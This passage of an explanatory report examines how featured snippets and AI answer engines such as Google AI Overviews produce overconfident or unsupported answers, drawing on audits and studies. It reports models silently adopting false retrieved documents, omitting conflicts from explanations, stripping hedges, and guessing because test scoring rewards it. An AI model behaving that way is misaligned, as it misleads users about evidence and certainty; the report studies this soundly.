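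These scores understate how accurate the snippets were, because Nguyen defined accuracy as the amount of factual information, so a short passage could lose marks even if every word was true. The sources were also well known. The drug reference site RxList supplied 17 of the snippets, WebMD five and the FDA two. But a patient who took a few lines as complete instructions could misuse the drug.

*Searching for Representation* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that a good page can produce a bad answer. Lurie and Mulligan tested how well Google identified people's representatives in Congress. They asked 150 online workers to search for their own representative, to learn how people phrase the question. They then ran searches based on those phrasings for places across California in two rounds in May 2020, collecting 1,803 pages of results in each round.

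Lurie and Mulligan counted a top result as likely to mislead if it named just one California representative, and that person either didn't represent the area or was only one of several who did. A job advert or a list of names didn't count, because a reasonable person would keep looking. By this test, 12% of top results were likely to mislead in each round. Their counts also allow a comparison by source:

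| Top result | Likely to mislead, round 1 | Likely to mislead, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet from Wikipedia | 107 of 680 (16%) | 120 of 730 (16%) |
| Snippet from another site | 47 of 310 (15%) | 29 of 169 (17%) |
| Ordinary result | 57 of 813 (7%) | 61 of 904 (7%) |

Snippets from Wikipedia were misleading about as often as snippets from other sources, but Lurie and Mulligan found no Wikipedia article that named a wrong representative. Google's error was to use a true statement to answer a different question. Five congressional districts covered parts of the city of San Diego, but Google kept returning the article on the 52nd, so searchers saw only that district's representative, Scott Peters. Lurie and Mulligan suspect Google chose this article because one sentence near the top used the words "San Diego" seven times. The same sentence explained that the district covered only the coastal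 and central parts of the city, but the snippet left that out.

The ordinary results did better partly because some of them gave no answer. The House of Representatives runs an official lookup tool, but its listing in Google's results didn't include the representative's name, so people had to click through to find it. The accurate information was available there, but not in a passage that Google could extract for a snippet. Snippets also appeared for different searches from ordinary top results, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

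### Google starts comparing pages

Google had a rule against snippets that contradicted expert consensus on civic, medical, scientific or historical matters. Lurie and Mulligan pointed out that Google used the rule to remove snippets, not to choose them, and relied on users to report violations. Sullivan had already seen that relying on user reports was a weakness, because people who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to hear that he is, and people who would object rarely run the search.

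In August 2022, Search Engine Roundtable covered Google's announcement that it had begun checking some snippets against other pages. Google used an AI model, the Multitask Unified Model (MUM), to check whether other high-quality sources agreed with a snippet's callout, even if they worded it differently. The callout is the few words that Google prints in larger type above the passage. In Google's example, it gave the time sunlight takes to reach Earth as 8⅓ minutes. Google said the check had "meaningfully improved" callouts but gave no error rate from before or after.

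This changed what a snippet meant, because a callout could now have support from pages that the reader didn't see. But the check covered only the callout, so the rest of the passage could still contain a mistake like Mom Junction's. Google's post described consensus as many good sources agreeing on a fact, but didn't mention whether they had got it from each other. Agreement also wouldn't have solved the San Diego problem, since every good source would agree that Scott Peters represented San Diego but would also name four other people.

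The same update dealt with questions with no true answer. Someone who asked when Snoopy, the cartoon dog, assassinated Abraham Lincoln had received a snippet highlighting the correct date of the assassination, which implied that Snoopy had done it.

Google trained its systems to detect false premises like this one and reported showing 40% fewer snippets in such cases. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the change removed. For some searches with poor results, Google also began showing a notice that there weren't "many great results".

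### Two boxes that disagree

In 2018 Google admitted that its featured snippets could contradict each other. People who asked whether reptiles were good pets got the opposite answer from people who asked whether they were bad pets, because Google's systems favoured pages that matched the wording of the question. Few people would ask both questions, so few would see the contradiction. But after AI Overviews arrived, Google sometimes showed two answers to the same question on the same page.

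Hu and colleagues compared featured snippets with AI Overviews by putting 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google in April 2025. About two-thirds of the questions came from a public collection of real Bing searches. The rest were sets of questions worded in neutral, positive and negative ways, such as whether a food is "safe" or "unsafe". AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and snippets for 32.5%. Both appeared for 322 questions.

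Three people coded whether the two answers were consistent. Answers counted as consistent if one only added detail or put the same information in other words. The coders sorted the rest into three types, judging the whole answers and then only the text that Google had highlighted, which is all a hurried reader might see:

| Type of inconsistency | Whole answers | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
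| Different times, amounts or likelihoods | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

On a trial set of 100 pairs, the coders' agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is reasonable for this kind of judgement, though individual pairs could still be disputed.

If two answers exclude each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one has a probability of 0.5 or less. If both boxes present their answers as fact, at least one overstates its certainty. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing which answer is right, which Hu and colleagues didn't try to determine. Agreement between two boxes doesn't show that their certainty is justified, since both may be wrong.

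This argument fits at least some of the 322 pairs. In one, the AI Overview called lunch meat generally safe during pregnancy but recommended heating it, while the snippet called it unsafe. With a small change, the argument also fits feta, which the snippet listed among the foods that are safe in pregnancy and the AI Overview warned can be unsafe. Feta made from unpasteurised milk may carry *Listeria*, bacteria that can cause a miscarriage, so its safety depends on the milk. By leaving out that condition, the snippet made the safety of feta seem more certain than it is.

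Other mismatched pairs don't show that either answer was overconfident. In one pair, one answer said that babies can start cereal at around six months, and the other said that they can eat it by seven or eight months. Both can be true. In another, the question was how to bring up a newborn. The AI Overview gave advice on raising a child, while the snippet explained how to lift one. One of them misunderstood the question, but neither was necessarily overconfident. The 32.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of pairs in this sample that prove overconfidence. The strongest evidence comes from the pairs with directly opposite answers, but there are only about six of them. Many of the pairs with mismatched numbers probably also show overconfidence.

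The total also depends on the mix of questions. Hu and colleagues deliberately sampled similar numbers of several question types. Questions beginning with "when" produced numerical mismatches in 57.4% of pairs, so ordinary searches with fewer "when" questions would probably produce fewer mismatches.

Disreputable websites don't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Health sites supplied 67% of the snippets, led by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Healthline and the Mayo Clinic. Wikipedia dominated in the earlier studies but supplied only about five of the 490 snippets on this subject. Hu and colleagues were concerned that business and shopping sites supplied 12% of snippets, compared with 8% of ordinary results. But the classification service they used had classified NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information site, as a business site. Without NHS Inform, the figures are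 about 9% and 7%.

Google was already withholding some AI answers from users. Hu and colleagues found 157 hidden AI Overviews in the code of results pages. When a featured snippet appeared on the same page, 31% of the hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones.

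## How does one web page become a confident answer?

A featured snippet usually sounded certain because the page it copied did. An answer engine writes its own text, so its answer can sound certain for other reasons too. The search may find only one page on the subject. The model may then accept that page's claims too readily, answer a question that the page doesn't settle, or drop the page's cautious wording. Its training may have encouraged these behaviors.

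### The only page that matches

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, a reporter got an answer from one that "eating the right rocks can be good for you", because rocks contain important minerals. Fortune (2024) connected the answer with a satirical article in the Onion. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in Google's *AI Overviews* that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the answer became famous, and that very few pages discussed the question seriously. She called this a data void. But a company that makes geology software had republished the satire on its website, and the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to it as one of the only sites on the subject.

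Reid also wrote that Google had built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up. The rocks answer met that requirement. Search software ranks pages relative to each other, so a joke can rank first when almost nothing else matches the question. Republication may have made the problem worse by moving the joke from a famous satirical site to one that looked like an authority on rocks, much as the Klan's claim about President Harding had ended up on a Nigerian news site.

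The glue answer has a different history. It was advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Reid attributed it to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums, and MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traced some of that week's strange answers to spoof comments about ten years old. There is plenty of serious advice online about sliding cheese, so a data void doesn't explain this answer well. More likely, the forum post closely matched the question and the system treated it as serious advice.

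Reid defended AI Overviews by saying that such questions are rare and that the feature was about as accurate as featured snippets, though she gave no figure. She did report that Google had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so an answer could be wrong without counting as a violation. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts. Nine months later an AI Overview cited the April Fools' story about bees powering computers, and in 2026 another used Germain's hot-dog post.

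An answer with many links may draw most of its text from a few pages. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) analysed the pages cited in response to 602 prompts. ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 pages per prompt, Google 12.1 and Perplexity, another answer engine, 16.4. They also scored each cited page from 0 to 1 on how strongly it appeared to shape the answer, based on signs such as shared wording and the number of paragraphs that referred to it. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, while those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. The score measures resemblance, so it can't show which page a claim came from, but it suggests that many of the pages Google and Perplexity cited contributed little to their answers.

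### Following the page

A model that receives a bad page could still reject it, because training has taught it a lot about the world. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models do this. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document containing the answer. They first asked each model the questions without the documents, to see how it would answer from training alone. Then they changed the answer in each document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and asked again with the document included.

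The table shows what happened when the model's first answer and the document disagreed and one of them was right. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Adopted a wrong document over its own right answer | Adopted a right document over its own wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 1.8 |
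| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 1.3 |

A model has to defer to documents sometimes, because one that always relied on its training instead couldn't report yesterday's news. By Goldman's standard for followers, GPT-4o did distinguish right documents from wrong ones, though weakly. When it replaced its own answer with the document's, the switch added about as much evidence for that answer as a second web page with an even chance of having been copied from the first.

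Models repeated plausible errors more often than absurd ones, and plausible errors are also the ones readers are less likely to notice. In one question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, GPT-4o repeated a document's figure of 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, but it ignored the document when the figure was 300 mg. It also repeated a false claim that a man born in Simferopol was born in Sevastopol, but not a claim that he was born in "Simpsonsopolis".

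Models also deferred more when they had assigned a low probability to their own first answer. This probably makes data voids more dangerous. If the web has hardly any pages on a subject, the training data probably had little on it either, so the model is likely to assign its own answer a low probability and defer to the one page it finds.

The rocks answer doesn't fit this pattern, because the claim was absurd and a language model should have had plenty of evidence against it. The model behind AI Overviews may have repeated the claim anyway because Google had customised the model to work from search results, which may have made it less likely to contradict them.

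Earlier experiments had found very different rates of deference to documents. Models kept their trained answer 47% of the time in a 2021 study where researchers swapped a name in the document, but followed fluent false documents 96% of the time in a 2024 study. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the planted evidence. If that is right, a well-written false page will fool a model more often than a clumsy one. The paper also cites a test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tasks calling for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

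Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do somewhat better. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, found them more reliable than other models when they could answer correctly without searching but the search returned bad documents. But better reasoning hasn't removed the problem. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models usually adopted the document's answer on all but one set of questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

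That study also compared the models' reasoning with the explanations they gave users. In the most common pattern, called silent adoption, the model followed the conflicting document without noting any conflict. In another, the model pointed out the conflict but followed the document anyway. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations, so they sometimes left out a warning that the reader needed. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its explanations than in its reasoning.

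### Answering when the text doesn't settle the question

A page can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the web's 404 "Page Not Found" error: which famous laboratory had the Room 404 that gave the error its name? A passage placing the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one explaining that the error means a server can't find a page is relevant but insufficient.

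The CERN story is a myth, according to Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there. The passage is still sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which allows the text to contain a wrong answer so that a system can apply the label before anyone knows the right one. Germain's hot-dog post was sufficient context too. Checking for sufficiency can therefore stop a model from going beyond its page, but it doesn't establish whether the page is credible.

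Joren and colleagues used three collections of test questions to compare how models behave with and without sufficient text. They had a language model label whether the text retrieved for each question was sufficient, after confirming that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. Supplying documents made the models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

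Part of that fall is intended, since many of the documents did contain the answer. Gemini's starting figure also probably reflects how it interpreted the instructions more than its knowledge. The wrong answers are better evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when the text didn't contain enough information to answer. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. Still, in many of these cases the model would have done better to decline to answer.

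Retrieved text seems to push models towards answering mainly when it looks useful. *IRB* included questions with false premises, which a model should refuse to answer. Models handled these worst when they could have rejected the premise without the search and the search had also returned accurate text, apparently because having the text made them more likely to answer. They did best when the search returned obviously irrelevant documents, which they ignored. Models also often answer when the retrieved texts contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting records and the option of replying that the question couldn't be answered, and most of the models usually chose one record's answer.

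Refusing every time the text is insufficient would be too strict, because the models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the text supplied a fact they had been missing, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. For some models, a system that combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers, among those it gave, by up to 10%.

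### Losing the hedges

Careful writers use phrases such as "in this sample" to limit whom a finding covers, and phrases such as "the authors suggest" to limit how certain it sounds. Language models often remove both kinds of phrase.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied the first kind of limit in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without quantifying it, put a past result in the present tense or recommended an action. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in a group of young patients. Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and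 safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When simply asked for summaries, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 with a broad conclusion and Llama 3.3 produced 89. Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the originals. None differed from them by a statistically significant amount, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40 broad summaries, came close to a significant difference. Specialists had already summarised the full articles for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary.

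These figures don't show that the broader conclusions were false, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared them with the original wording and didn't judge whether the evidence would have supported a wider claim. Their test is also strict, since it counts a change from coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to coffee "does not significantly increase" them as a broadening. The broadened claims often kept a "may" or a "suggests", so the study is much clearer evidence that models drop limits on scope, such as "in this sample", than that they drop hedges, such as "the authors suggest".

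*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested certainty directly, with newer models. Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. People often disagree on such judgments, but the model matched the average view of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator did.

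When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty 37.5–64% of the time. When asked to rewrite it in the style of *The New York Times*, some changed its certainty about 75% of the time. In one radiology example, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Most models strengthened claims 1.5–2 times as often as they weakened them.

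Larger models didn't consistently solve the problem, and they erred in different directions. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened 31.7% of claims and weakened 24%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened 49.9% and weakened 19.6%. GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Another test, in which five smaller models summarised 500 academic abstracts, is probably closer to what an answer engine does. Those models strengthened 11–23% of the claims and weakened far fewer, although Belem and colleagues hadn't checked their method for whole documents against human judgement.

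The two studies had conflicting results on one possible fix, setting a model's temperature to zero so that it chooses the likeliest next word instead of sampling among several. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this greatly reduced broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty. Instructions helped more when they named the fault. Telling models to preserve certainty, along with the meaning and the facts, cut the distortion in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9%. The remaining errors were split about equally between raising and lowering certainty.

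Some expressions of caution are lost more easily than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese health videos. When a retrieval system selected the text, conversational expressions of doubt became rarer, while the rate of formal ones didn't change significantly. When text is shortened this way, a person thinking aloud on a forum or in a video may therefore end up sounding surer than a scientist would.

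A claim may also lose hedges before the answer engine finds it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had models paraphrase their own paraphrases of radiology findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the findings after one round and 40% after five. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is consistent with researchers using the models to write, but other changes in the field could have contributed. If a page is an AI rewrite of another AI rewrite, an answer engine can copy its wording exactly and still overstate the original claim.

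### Why a model guesses

A model's habits come from training that took place long before anyone asked the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers encourage guessing by the way they score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

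answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of AI models and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth offered partial credit. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so training a model to score well on such tests rewards confident guessing.

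They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. In the worked example, one page had raised the claim's probability to 0.5. Repeating that claim gains half a point on average under ordinary scoring but loses 4 points on average under the proposed scoring, so the model should decline to answer.

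Kalai and colleagues say their argument also covers models with search, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to yield a confident answer. That fits the results on insufficient text well, but it fits Germain's post less well because the search did yield an answer there. If a model wrongly treats a page's claim as 95% likely, it will repeat the claim even with a confidence threshold of 90%. Better scoring would penalise that mistake during training, but the model would still need some way to recognise a weak page.

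The argument is also more about whether a model answers than how it words the answer. If a grader accepts both "Germain" and "Germain, according to his own website" as correct, naming the source doesn't change the model's score. The scoring explains why a model might not learn to add such a phrase, but not why it would delete one that was already on the page. Kalai and colleagues show that an incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much of the guessing it causes.

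Human preferences may also help explain the wording. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound sure. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models began to favour expressions of certainty after this kind of training, and that ratings were lower for answers that expressed doubt. That study used question answering, so it doesn't establish why models drop hedges when they rewrite a text. Models may simply have learned the style of science journalism, which often drops hedges too.

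### An illustration: one sentence through all five steps

The following example is invented. A health blog reports, "In this sample of 38 office workers, the authors suggest, chewing fennel seeds after lunch may have reduced headaches." Someone asks an answer engine whether fennel stops headaches.

The search finds four pages about fennel, but only the blog mentions headaches. The model learned little about fennel and headaches in training, so it has little to weigh against the blog's claim and relies on it. A possible effect in 38 people doesn't settle whether fennel stops headaches in general, and the model could reply that nobody knows yet. But the passage is on the right subject, so the model answers yes.

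As the model writes its answer, it drops "in this sample of 38 office workers", so the finding now seems to apply to everyone. It also drops "the authors suggest" and changes "may have reduced" to "reduces". Its training did little to discourage these changes. On most tests, "nobody knows yet" would have scored nothing, while a plain "yes" might have scored a point.

The reader sees: "Yes. Chewing fennel seeds after lunch reduces headaches." Four links follow, three of them to pages that don't mention headaches.

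## How often do AI answers go wrong or outrun their sources?

An auditor of the fennel answer could check whether fennel seeds reduce headaches, or whether any of the four linked pages contains that claim. Researchers have run both kinds of check on live answer engines, and an answer can pass one while failing the other. For example, Germain's hot-dog ranking was false, but an auditor comparing the AI answers with his page would have marked them as supported.

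### Do the cited pages contain the claims?

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared the claims in thousands of AI Overviews with the pages those Overviews cited. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that browsing history couldn't affect the results. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for other searches.

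A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the Overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of every page its Overview cited. It sorted 98,020 claims into five groups:

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a cited page gave that time for 2025) |
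| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one cited page had 2023) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it was to loop around without entering orbit) |
| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale through AXS |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups, 11.0% of all claims, as unsupported. Like Hu and colleagues, they didn't assess which answers were true. Their count also misses some overconfidence. They counted the Oscars claim as supported, although the Overview had apparently presented the previous year's finishing time as this year's schedule. The *Good Grief* claim is closer to this report's subject, because the Overview gave one date without qualification when its sources gave two.

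Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each group, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to the Overviews. The model was less thorough at finding claims. In a sample of 100 Overviews, it extracted 1,379 claims and missed another 273.

The bigger gap in the evidence is social media, because the software didn't read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which often block automated visitors. Of the claims marked as contradicted or missing, 59.9% came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Live information also caused false alarms. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because weather pages had changed before the software read them. The true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably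 below 11%, but it is unlikely to be as low as 5.3%, since the unread pages won't have supported every doubtful claim.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an answer's sources was largely independent of how well those sources supported its claims. A model can misreport a Reuters article as easily as a blog post, which suggests that Google can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing more reputable pages.

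Trending searches are also an unusual sample. Sports made up 51% of them and health 0.5%. Health claims had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from 74 Overviews. A search usually trends because many people are writing about a recent event. Answer engines are most likely to find only one page on obscure questions, such as who is the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism, and those questions rarely trend.

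### Are the answers right?

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a start-up that helps customers build AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI published for testing language models. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, which reprints the newspaper's article, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Google switched AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds, and accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

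The newspaper applied this error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes nearly every search produces an AI Overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the trending sample, the same calculation gives about 7 million an hour. Both estimates also assume that AI Overviews get everyday questions wrong as often as they got the questions in Oumi's test wrong.

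Google objected to that assumption. In Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, a spokesperson complained that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old, error-filled benchmark whose questions differ from those people really ask. SimpleQA's writers did choose questions that had tripped up GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but defended testing the product through its ordinary interface, since outside researchers have no better access.

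The complaint about errors in the benchmark probably matters less. Webb (2026) replies in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version made by Google itself. Oumi checked its AI grading software by hand, but one of the samples it describes had only 25 answers.

Ordinary questions may be easier than SimpleQA's, which would make Google's real accuracy higher than 91%. But every SimpleQA question has a single undisputed answer that doesn't change over time. Many questions people ask a search engine, such as whether fennel stops headaches, have no such answer. Answers to those questions can overstate their evidence in ways that this kind of test can't detect.

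Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported the answers, which it could do for 1,609 of the questions. AI Overviews did much worse on this check. In 39% of cases, the AI Overview was correct and its sources supported everything in it. In another 52%, it answered the question correctly but included at least one claim that the sources didn't support. In the remaining 9%, the answer was wrong.

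*The New York Times* reported that the share of correct answers lacking full support rose from 37% to 56% with Gemini 3. Webb gives the same figures, but as shares of all answers to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is large either way, but 158 questions is a small sample, and the larger set of 1,609 covers only Gemini 3.

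### Why 11% and more than half can both be right

The two audits tested the same product within weeks of each other. Their results seem to conflict sharply, mostly because one is a share of claims and the other is a share of answers.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending in the US | SimpleQA questions |
| Answers checked for support | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Claims per answer | About 13 | About 3 |
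| Text compared with each claim | Full cited pages, except social media | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one such claim | 58% | 57% of the correct answers |

The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to include an unsupported one. If each of 13 claims had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, only 0.89 to the power of 13, or 22%, of answers would have no unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found a higher share, 42%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers. The other 58% had at least one, so the two audits' results are similar when measured per answer.

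Oumi's rate per claim is three times as high, and differences in method can explain at least part of the gap. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi compared claims with those passages alone, so it would have marked a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text from the cited pages, or pages that it didn't show the user. Models may also find less to cite for SimpleQA's obscure questions.

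Which of these figures matters depends on how a reader uses the answer. Someone who takes one fact from an AI Overview on a trending topic has at most about an 11% chance of taking one that the cited pages don't support. Someone who copies the whole Overview into an essay will more often than not copy at least one unsupported claim. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a 2025 audit of medical answers that found the same difference. For one of the best systems, about 30% of individual claims lacked support, but nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

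### Does Google cite better or worse websites than it used to list?

A supported claim is worth more if it comes from a reliable page, but two large audits disagree on whether AI Overviews cite more reliable sites than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues ran the same 11,372 searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually from 243 countries, and found that Overviews cited more low-credibility sites than the ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

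Both audits relied on existing website ratings, which cover only part of the web. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated 19% of the sites cited in Overviews and 21% of those in ordinary results. They also merged its medium and low ratings into a single "low credibility" group. Xu and colleagues used a score that combines several sets of ratings and was available for 60% of the Overviews' links and 49% of the first-page links.

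But the choice of ratings doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings, the Overviews still came out ahead. The searches are a likelier explanation. Aral and colleagues drew most of their searches from older collections of questions, while Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending in spring 2026. Google may also have changed how it chooses sources in the months between the studies.

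The advantage that Xu and colleagues found for Google's Overviews may come mainly from linking to fewer user-generated pages, rather than from choosing better publications. Social media and other user-generated pages made up 41% of first-page links but only 14% of links in Overviews, and such sites score badly (Facebook gets 0.41). The Overviews' lead shrank to 0.008 when the comparison covered only sites that a second set of ratings also included, and to 0.005 with a third set. That third set, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, gave no clear advantage to either side.

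Readers can't easily check an Overview by scrolling down, because about 30% of the sites cited in Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search.

### News and voting

The first audits of news answers tested only whether an answer engine could identify where a text came from. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. According to Aral and colleagues, the tools got the source wrong about 60% of the time.

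The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some also cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. Such a link can support everything in an answer and still make one newspaper's report look like another outlet's work. The products have changed a lot since the test, so it is better evidence of the kinds of errors they make than of how often they make them now.

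Greenberg, in *AI Chatbots Fail to Accurately Represent News, BBC Finds*, reports that the BBC asked four chatbots 100 questions about the news and had journalists judge each answer as a whole. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, with 22 public broadcasters and about 3,000 answers. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. News organisations have an interest in how AI companies use their work, but their journalists are well placed to notice when an answer distorts a story.

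Other audits test chatbots on claims already known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported somewhat better results a year later, with chatbots debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search tools, which were never perfectly neutral or useful either. Few of these audits make that comparison, so while they can show that chatbots make mistakes, they can't show that people were better informed before.

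Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several responded with misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. This test doesn't measure how often models get ordinary questions wrong, but it does show that publishing an accurate page online doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. If Full Fact's article were the only debunking available, a model that relied on it would be giving a correct answer from a single source.

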